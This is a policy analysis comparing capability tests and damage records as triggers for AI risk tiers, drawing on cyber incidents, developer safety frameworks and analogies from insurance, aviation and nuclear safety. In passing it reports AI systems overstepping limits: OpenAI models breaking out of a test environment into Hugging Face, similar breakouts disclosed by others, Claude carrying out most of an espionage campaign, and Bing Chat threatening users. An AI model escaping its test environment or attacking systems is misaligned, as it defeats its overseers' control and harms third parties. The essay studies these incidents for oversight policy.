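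These figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

If the cyber lag stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by around March or April 2027. A damage rating of Astra that took a year would then come after people could download a similar model and run it without OpenAI's safeguards. A capability rating also has a deadline when a model's weights will be public, because the developer has one chance to get the tests right before release, and better ways of drawing out the model's abilities may appear afterward.

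### Which came first in cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks are the best case for comparing the two kinds of warning, because both developers' ratings and real attacks have dates.

| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft disclose that state-linked hackers have used AI models for research, translation and help with code | Real-world use |
| First half of 2025 | Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro has reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, below the critical level | Capability test |
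| August 2025 | Anthropic discloses that a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them | Harm |
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign that it discloses in November | Harm |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time | Capability rating |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Harm, during a test |
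| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Capability rating |

In the espionage campaign, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a handful of key decisions. The campaign came nearly five months before OpenAI first applied its High rating, so at that level real attacks came before the rating. Google had issued its alert before the campaign, but only to warn that a threshold was getting close.

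The comparison is rough, since OpenAI was rating its own model and the attackers used Anthropic's. Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold, so it had no tier that Claude could have reached before the campaign. The campaign also may not show that Claude had reached anything like High. People picked the targets, the group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, and Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work. Even a correctly set capability threshold can miss attacks like this, because people can do real harm with a model below it.

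At the Critical level, by contrast, OpenAI rated Astra before releasing it, and so before anyone outside the company could misuse it. The rating was not a complete surprise, though, because the breach at Hugging Face had already shown what a less capable model could do when tests went wrong.

Anthropic noticed the espionage because the attackers were using its service, where it could see suspicious activity and close accounts. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, only the victims could have noticed. As open models improve, detection may become one of the slowest steps in a damage rating.

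### Should governments wait for evidence?

In 2024, several members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had caused mass casualties. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that new rules should wait until people understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, calling for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies.

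Critics sometimes underrate the case for waiting. A government that acts on a forecast may guard against the wrong danger, and rules are hard to repeal once agencies and companies have adapted to them. Forecasts about AI have also overstated the danger, as they did with novices in the laboratory. But Cotra's forecast was wrong in the other direction, so the record of bad forecasts is weaker support for waiting than it first appears.

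Casper and colleagues, who collected these calls for evidence, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. They can train a language model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, but the subtler associations that remain are harder to find. A policy that responds only to existing evidence would neglect harms that companies hide or that nobody knows how to measure.

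Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that regulation might affect and did not disclose them in the original article, which later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. This is a good reason to check who is asking for delay, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who makes it as one group.

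Casper and colleagues' most useful argument separates two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. Companies may prefer not to write risks down unless the law requires it, since a lawyer could use the documents against them in court.

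Critics could object that the paperwork is a burden and that reports make heavier rules more likely. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding items, and that heavier rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers. The second reply seems right to me, but it won't reassure a company that expects lawmakers to overreact to whatever it reports.

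Risk tiers contain both process rules, such as a duty to test a model or report on it, and substantive rules, such as a halt to development or a limit on who may use the model. So the argument supports testing every advanced model before any harm occurs, but it doesn't by itself show that a worrying result should trigger restrictions. Justifying restrictions also requires the argument that some harms are irreversible or grow too quickly to stop.

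California waited until after the Hugging Face breach to pursue stronger rules. Although supporters of waiting can say that the evidence arrived and the harm was small, nothing guaranteed that the first clear warning would be mild.

### Using the time

An early warning is useful mainly because it lets people act before the danger spreads. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how long people have. If a closed model shows a new cyber ability and open models match it six months later, banks, hospitals and software companies have about half a year to repair their systems while the developer can still control who uses the ability. The emergency fixes for PHP show how that can work. Early research on the ozone hole and global warming was similar. According to a history that Casper and colleagues quote, scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected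 it, and the predictions led people to look for it.

An early warning helps only if somebody acts on it. A six-month warning is of little use to a hospital that needs eight months to replace its software, and of none to a company that never hears about the test result. Speed of publication therefore matters as well as speed of testing. The 47 days between METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 and their publication would take up about a quarter of a six-month warning.

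Early warnings also include false alarms, and when dangerous models are rare, most warnings can be false even if the tests are very accurate. Suppose developers test 100 models, two of which are dangerous, and the tests flag 95 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. On average, they flag 1.9 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so more than four in five alarms are false.

Those alarms can still be worth having. With the earlier invented figures of $500 million for a year of precautions and $200 billion for a catastrophe, taking precautions after all 11.7 alarms would cost $5.85 billion, or about $3.1 billion for each dangerous model caught. The precautions would pay for themselves if they cut each dangerous model's chance of causing the catastrophe by more than about 1.5 percentage points. For a repairable harm of $1 billion, the same precautions would lose money even if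 they always worked.

The sum leaves out how false alarms affect the people who hear them. Most US tornado warnings are also false alarms, and forecasters worry that residents will stop taking shelter. If a developer announces a dangerous new capability every few months and nothing visibly goes wrong, fewer people may act on a later warning that turns out to be correct.

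## What conduct does each kind of rating reward?

An AI developer, unlike a tornado, can change its behavior to get a lower rating. A higher tier may require months of work on safeguards or delay a release, so the developer has a reason to stay in a lower one. It can do so in ways that make people safer or in ways that change only the rating.

### Finding less capability

Developers do most of their own capability testing, so they can easily get a lower rating by testing less thoroughly. Testers decide how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and how to score its refusals. On one biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), an earlier model refused to answer, or gave a deliberately cautious answer, 30 percent of the time. Counting those responses as failures gives a score 30 percentage points lower than counting them as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes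 when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is the safer choice. A developer that wanted a lower score could count them as failures, and outsiders might never notice.

A developer can also avoid new tests by treating a new model as an old one. Gallagher describes a possible case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026, Google updated its "Deep Think" mode, and the updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's policy calls for testing after a "material increase in performance", but a spokesperson first said that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think users had already been using that model.

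Gallagher wrote the article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses developers of breaking their own rules, so it is one side's account. Its example from xAI, the developer of Grok, is harder to dismiss. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on the MASK benchmark. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. A company that keeps adjusting a model until it passes would tend to get scores just under the limit, though this score may be a coincidence.

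### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project then accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. Such a breach would also violate California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

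The dispute is about the entry in OpenAI's framework for "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. GPT-5.3-Codex was High, and the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

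OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

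The framework is more naturally read as requiring a report from OpenAI, which could have used it to argue that the model wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. The requirement appears in the entry on autonomy, which gives OpenAI's reading some support, but the sentence names High capability as the trigger and doesn't mention autonomy. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments that a misalignment report can make, which would be odd if a model without autonomy never needed a report.

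That argument would have been hard to make because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also conceded that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's actions only afterward, would not have been adequate for such a report. US government testers had seen the model keep finding new results after tens of hours of work on cyber tasks, although this doesn't show that it could run an attack without human direction.

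OpenAI also applied a different burden of proof to each question. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. For autonomy, it treated the lack of a clear demonstration as enough reason not to apply the extra safeguards. A developer that can choose the burden of proof for each question can often choose the resulting tier.

The same wording caused trouble again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Several safety advocates told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, that the models seemed to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed but said OpenAI might have grounds to dispute that rating. One route to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity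 levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. A second route requires a model to carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The dispute there would be over how novel the attack was and how well defended Hugging Face was. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In August, it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

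OpenAI does not always choose the lower tier. It rated Astra Critical a few weeks later, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it gathered evidence that its models behaved as intended. But after the breach, a low rating for Astra would have drawn much more criticism than one in February. A high rating can also advertise a model's power to customers.

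The legal penalty gives developers little reason to read their own rules strictly. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, and Anthropic's annual revenue at the time at nearly $20 billion, or about $385 million a week. If delaying a model by a week cost a company of that size only 1 percent of the week's revenue, it would lose $3.85 million, almost four times the maximum penalty for one violation.

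### Moving the threshold

A developer that writes its own policy can also change it. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The revised framework allowed the release of models rated High if they had adequate safeguards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of a "troubling trend" if companies drop risks from their policies just as AI systems get close to posing them.

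A company that revises its thresholds isn't always trying to evade them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates to 2023, before any model had come near its Critical thresholds. The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 is meant to add stricter monitoring during training. A company that could never change its thresholds would be stuck with its worst early guesses. But a company learns most about a threshold when a model is about to cross it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from moving it.

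### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. It now publishes one list of measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry.

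Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show whether the biological risk was low or high, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments were more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the protections that more capable models would need looked impossible for one company to achieve. For example, RAND considers its highest security standard "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies.

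These reasons stem from a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all were careful but loses by being careful alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

Some invented numbers show when the argument works. Suppose a careful developer has 20 percent of the market, and each unit of use of its models carries a risk of 1. Its rivals have the other 80 percent, with a risk of 3 per unit. The total risk is:

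0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6

If the careful developer withdraws, the total risk rises to 3 when all its customers move to rivals and falls to 2.4 when none do. Withdrawing reduces the risk only if fewer than a third of the customers move.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from training or testing a new model, as happened at Hugging Face, because customers may have no equally strong rival model to switch to. It is weakest for whichever company is ahead. Anthropic partly accepts this and commits to doing more if it has a clear lead.

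Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, gave another reason for the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but his account is unusually direct evidence that strict consequences can distort the measurement that triggers them.

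Anthropic has replaced the promise to pause with a public roadmap of safety goals and a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. These reports do not block a release, so their writers have less reason to play down what they find.

### Two assessments of the rewrite

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the new version and became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely. The policy had contained an escape clause since its first version, where it applied only in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used the clause and been tempted to understate the risk it was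 adding, or admitted that it would not pause, and they prefer the last option.

However, they think that if the company reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release anyway, people won't react as they would have to a pause, which would have been a credible warning. They also object that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They would have liked more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

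In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi judges the new policy much more harshly. The policy mostly requires a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic decides what counts as strong. According to thezvi, a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that the model is safe. The old safety levels were useful, thezvi argues, because they constrained Anthropic, which would at least have had to admit breaking them.

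Anthropic's handling of its AI research thresholds supports thezvi's worry. The company had promised that if a model crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, it would make a case that it had dealt with the risks. In February 2026, just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic removed it and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The old threshold may have been in the wrong place, but an outsider who saw only the change could not tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or getting out of its promise.

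Anthropic has since tightened some of the new policy. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

The law may also reward vague promises, because punishing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to comply with it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most serious risks and handle legal duties elsewhere.

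### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker, provided it stays more protective than the rival. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said in response to the policy that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

The duty to stay more protective than a rival still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards let through 1 percent of attacks and the rival's let through 20 percent, OpenAI could let through 15 percent and still be more protective, although 15 times as many attacks would succeed on its own model. The more important condition is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The change would do that if some attackers wouldn't find the rival's model or couldn't run it. OpenAI itself judges whether this condition is met.

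A clause can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. But neither kind of clause helps when every company is waiting for the others, which is why both companies now say they want common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards.

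### What damage ratings reward

The big advantage of a damage rating is that it rewards safeguards that work. Suppose two developers release equally capable models to equally many people, and one blocks 99 percent of attacks while the other blocks 80 percent. Both models would be in the same capability tier, but the second would cause about 20 times as much damage, so a damage rating would give its developer a reason to improve. A damage rating would also reward methods that no regulator had thought of, and a developer whose model kept hurting people could not get a good rating by passing a weak test.

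But a developer can also lower its recorded damage by hiding incidents. If it keeps few logs, it may not even have to lie, because it has little evidence to hide. OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face attack to its own tests because it had records. Under a damage rating, those records would have raised its tier, while a company that didn't monitor its models might have had no damage on record.

Companies sometimes disclose what they could have hidden. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that OpenAI revealed its part in the breach although California's law did not require it to, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so silence would have been risky for OpenAI. Two weeks later, in a letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticized OpenAI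 for failing to confirm that its test environment was really isolated. The criticism seems fair, but another company might conclude that disclosure brings trouble.

A developer that can't hide an incident can still dispute its cause. Reasonable estimates of AI's share of the Binance loss could differ a hundredfold, and a company whose tier depended on the estimate would find experts to argue for a lower one.

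A developer rated by observed damage can also rely on luck. If its recklessness creates a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, it has about a 90 percent chance of keeping a clean record for five years. An executive who expects to leave within that time will probably be gone before any catastrophe happens, and will benefit every year from the money saved on safety.

### The preparedness paradox

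Successful prevention makes a hazard look small, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Before 2000, governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on January 1, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth. They had some evidence, because countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. A quiet outcome alone therefore doesn't show whether a precaution was necessary.

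If a tier depends on recent damage, the paradox can produce a cycle. In the earlier example of a model that helps people break into office networks, public release causes $40 million of damage a year when safeguards let through 10 percent of attacks. A stricter tier that cut the share to 1 percent would reduce the damage to $4 million. If the regulator then moved the model to a tier that required no safeguards, every attack would get through and the damage would be $400 million. The regulator would raise the rating and require safeguards again only after those losses had occurred.

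A regulator could avoid this by asking what would happen without the safeguards. Answering that requires testing the model with its safeguards off, which is a capability test.

### Shavell's conditions

Economists have studied a similar choice for decades, between liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, and regulation, which controls their conduct beforehand. A damage tier, like liability, acts only after someone is hurt, though it imposes safeguards instead of compensation. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

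| Consideration | When liability works better | The case of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Private parties know more than the regulator | Mixed: developers know their models, governments know more about attackers |
| Ability to pay | The responsible party can pay for the whole harm | Yes for most everyday harms, no for the worst catastrophes |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can find and sue the responsible party | Often doubtful, because harm is hard to trace to one model |
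| Administrative cost | Supervising everyone would cost much more than handling the few cases of harm | Less important, because there are only a handful of leading developers |

The second consideration matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that does $100 billion of harm. If the disaster happens, the firm loses everything, but that covers only a tenth of the damage. The firm is considering two precautions. One would halve the chance of the disaster, while the other, an emergency shutdown system, would leave the chance the same but limit the harm to $20 billion.

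| Precaution | Yearly benefit to society | Yearly benefit to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance to 0.5% | 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million | 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million |
| Limit the harm to $20 billion | 1% × $80 billion = $800 million | $0 |

If the first precaution costs $200 million a year, it is worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the firm, which would lose $150 million by paying for it. The firm's benefit falls to $25 million if victims have only an even chance of proving that it was responsible. The shutdown system is better for society but worth nothing to the firm, which would go bankrupt at either $20 billion or $100 billion in damage. The threat of a higher tier adds no incentive here, because a bankrupt firm has no models left to rate.

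The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion. Gallagher gives OpenAI's value as $730 billion, so in principle it could pay for a $100 billion disaster. But that value depends on investors' expectations, which would probably collapse after such a disaster, and some of the harms that worry safety researchers are larger still.

Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive if an insurer were willing to sell $100 billion of cover. With no past catastrophes to study, the insurer would have to use tests and inspections to judge how dangerous the model was before setting a price, so the incentive would come from a forecast rather than from observed damage.

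### Injuries at work

Workers' compensation insurance is an example of tying money to a damage record. Under experience rating, an employer's premium rises if its workers have made many claims. The employer can lower the premium by preventing injuries or by keeping injured workers from filing claims.

Employers appear to do both. Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007) reviewed the research in *Systematic Review of the Prevention Incentives of Insurance and Regulatory Mechanisms for Occupational Health and Safety*. They found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that fines and citations for breaking safety rules do. Deaths are a useful check because employers can hardly hide them. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989), Moore and Viscusi estimated that US workplace death rates would be over 20 percent higher without workers'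 compensation, though this estimate covers the whole insurance system, not experience rating alone.

There is also evidence that employers suppress claims and injury reports. Hyatt and Kralj (1995) found that employers in Ontario contested more claims when their premiums depended on the outcome. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third said that companies or workers had pressed them to give insufficient treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded. The office listed fear of higher compensation costs among employers' reasons for underreporting.

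A fall in claims can therefore reflect either fewer injuries or less reporting. If workers report 80 of a company's 100 injuries and reports then fall to 64, the company may have prevented 20 injuries, with workers still reporting 80 percent of the rest, or it may still have 100 injuries, with workers reporting only 64 percent.

For AI, this suggests that damage-based incentives could help with frequent harms, such as fraud, that victims notice and can report on their own. A large employer has enough injuries each year for its record to indicate its risk, but no AI developer has a record of catastrophes from which an insurer could calculate a premium.

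### Near misses in the air

Aviation, by contrast, made it safe to admit mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

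The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and others report such events in confidence. NASA runs it and removes names before anyone else sees the reports, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's license, never learns who wrote them. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. The system has collected more than two million reports, and NASA uses them to warn of hazards such as confusing charts.

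The number of lives this has saved is much harder to estimate. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, calculated that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The team's work drew on safety reports, but better cockpit warning equipment and training also contributed, and nobody can isolate the effect of the confidential reports. The reports also don't show how often a hazard occurs, because people choose whether to submit them. They are useful for finding problems but a poor basis for rating anyone, which may be part of why people are willing to write them.

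AI has plenty of near misses to report, but keeping the reports confidential would be harder than in aviation. A pilot is one of hundreds of thousands. If only five to eight companies train the most advanced models, a report that a model escaped from a test environment nearly identifies the company, even without a name. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers and have no commercial secrets to protect. Aviation's separation of roles could carry over, so that the office that learns from a report is not the one that decides the punishment.

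### Would the remedies work?

Suppose an honest report would cost a developer $500 million in delays and new safeguards. If the developer hides the incident and someone discovers it, the developer pays the same $500 million plus a penalty for concealment. With a chance *q* of discovery, hiding stops paying when the penalty exceeds:

$500 million × (1 − q) ÷ q

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
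|---|---|
| 10% | $4.5 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion |
| 50% | $500 million |
| 80% | $125 million |

With a penalty of $1 million, as in SB 53, a company would expect to save money by hiding the incident unless the chance of discovery was above 99.8 percent. The calculation leaves out the company's reputation and its employees' consciences, both of which may matter more than the fine. Still, it suggests that raising the chance of discovery is as important as raising the penalty. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers probably does more to discourage hiding than its fines do, because hundreds of employees may know about a serious incident.

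Protected reporting instead lowers the cost of an honest report. If an honest report cost only $100 million, a 20 percent chance of discovery would make hiding at least as expensive as reporting, even with no extra penalty. But a regulator can waive little besides fines. If most of the $500 million would pay for safeguards that a dangerous model needs, waiving it would defeat the purpose of the report.

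Outside audits could address weak testing and self-serving interpretations of thresholds, depending on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

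AI audits are still closer to the old arrangement. Under OpenAI's framework, the company decides whether a model warrants outside testing. Anthropic selects its own reviewers, though the Trust must now approve them. It would be difficult to assign auditors at random while so few organizations can do the work, but a common fund and rechecks would not require many more organizations.

Auditors in Gujarat had a numerical limit to check, which phrases like "sufficiently minimize" and "strong argument" don't provide. Gallagher warns that an audit of Anthropic's legal compliance document would probably find full compliance, because the document demands so little. Gallagher's model is accounting, where an expert board writes the standards under a federal regulator and companies can't write their own. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the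 best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, and points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government to set the outcomes and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Those bodies would compete for developers' business, so without a rule like Gujarat's about who chooses and pays them, they too would have a reason to be lenient.

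## Can one scheme use both capability and damage?

A developer can lower a capability rating by testing less and a damage rating by hiding incidents. Doing both is harder, which is one reason for a scheme to use both ratings. Several other fields rate a hazard separately from its effects, though they differ in how they connect the two ratings.

### Earthquakes and software flaws

Seismologists keep the two ratings separate. The US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *What is the difference between earthquake magnitude and earthquake intensity?* that an earthquake has one magnitude, which measures its size at the source, and many intensities, which measure the shaking at particular places. An older USGS table, *Magnitude / Intensity Comparison*, lists IV to V as the typical maximum intensity near the epicenter for magnitudes from 4.0 to 4.9, enough to rattle dishes and perhaps break a few.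 But magnitude alone doesn't determine the harm. USGS points out that an earthquake that kills many people in a crowded area can have the same magnitude as one that only frightens wildlife.

An AI model could have one capability rating and a separate damage rating for each place that uses it, just as an earthquake has one magnitude and a separate intensity for each place it shakes. A hospital and a homework service might run the same model with very different records of harm. Seismologists can report magnitude and intensity separately because they don't have to decide what an earthquake is allowed to do next. But a regulator who has to choose one set of safeguards needs a rule for combining the capability and damage ratings.

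Computer security considers both how severe a software flaw is and whether attackers have used it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10 for severity, which does not account for how likely attackers are to use it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate list, Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), of flaws that attackers have already used.

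Severity only weakly predicts which flaws will join the KEV list. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) examined 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 that were not on the list 30 days after publication. CISA added 40 of them (0.10 percent) over the next 180 days. The top 5 percent by CVSS score included five of those 40, while a random 5 percent would have included about two. The top 5 percent by EPSS, a score that estimates the probability of exploitation, included 16, but EPSS did no better than CVSS on flaws from early 2026.

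CVSS usually gives exploited flaws high scores, but it scores many other flaws just as high. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found 13 known exploited flaws among 600 in Microsoft products, and 12 of the 13 scored above 7. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's top 5 percent, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws were tied at 9.8, so a tie-breaking rule decided which flaws with that score were included.

Waiting for attacks can leave defenders too little time to respond. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, attackers have used less than 4 percent of known flaws, but they are already using 42 percent of those flaws on the day they become public.

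In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set repair deadlines using both kinds of evidence. Staff answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw: whether it is on the KEV list, whether untrusted people can reach the affected machine over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers.

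| Publicly reachable | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if not on the KEV list | Deadline if on the KEV list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
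| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Known exploitation makes the requirement stricter in every row. A lack of known attacks never overrides the other three answers, so the most dangerous kind of flaw has a three-day deadline even when no attacks are known. An agency can extend that deadline to 60 days by taking the affected machine off public networks, but only if the flaw is not on the KEV list.

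CISA found that at one large agency, 1 percent of flaws fell in the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, a former head of CISA's KEV section, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet three-day deadlines. Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting them, so there is no evidence yet about how well the rule works.

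### Nuclear plants and vaccines

Nuclear regulators use a scale that rates near misses as well as accidents. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl was a Level 7, and a single death from radiation is a Level 4. Officials rate an event in three areas: its effects on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of "defense in depth", the layers of protection meant to prevent an accident. The highest of the three becomes the final rating.

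A failure of protection that harms nobody can reach Level 3 at most. Nuclear Engineering International lists Vandellòs in Spain, where a fire in 1989 disabled safety systems and nearly led to an accident. The designers included such events because a scale based only on consequences would put them all at Level 0, much as the Weather Service once gave unsurveyed tornadoes an EF0. They set the limit at Level 3 because these events only make an accident more likely.

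INES also partly addresses the preparedness paradox. Officials can rate a serious accident by the amount of radioactive material released instead of the doses people received. A well-run evacuation can keep doses low, and a rating based on doses would then make a major accident look minor.

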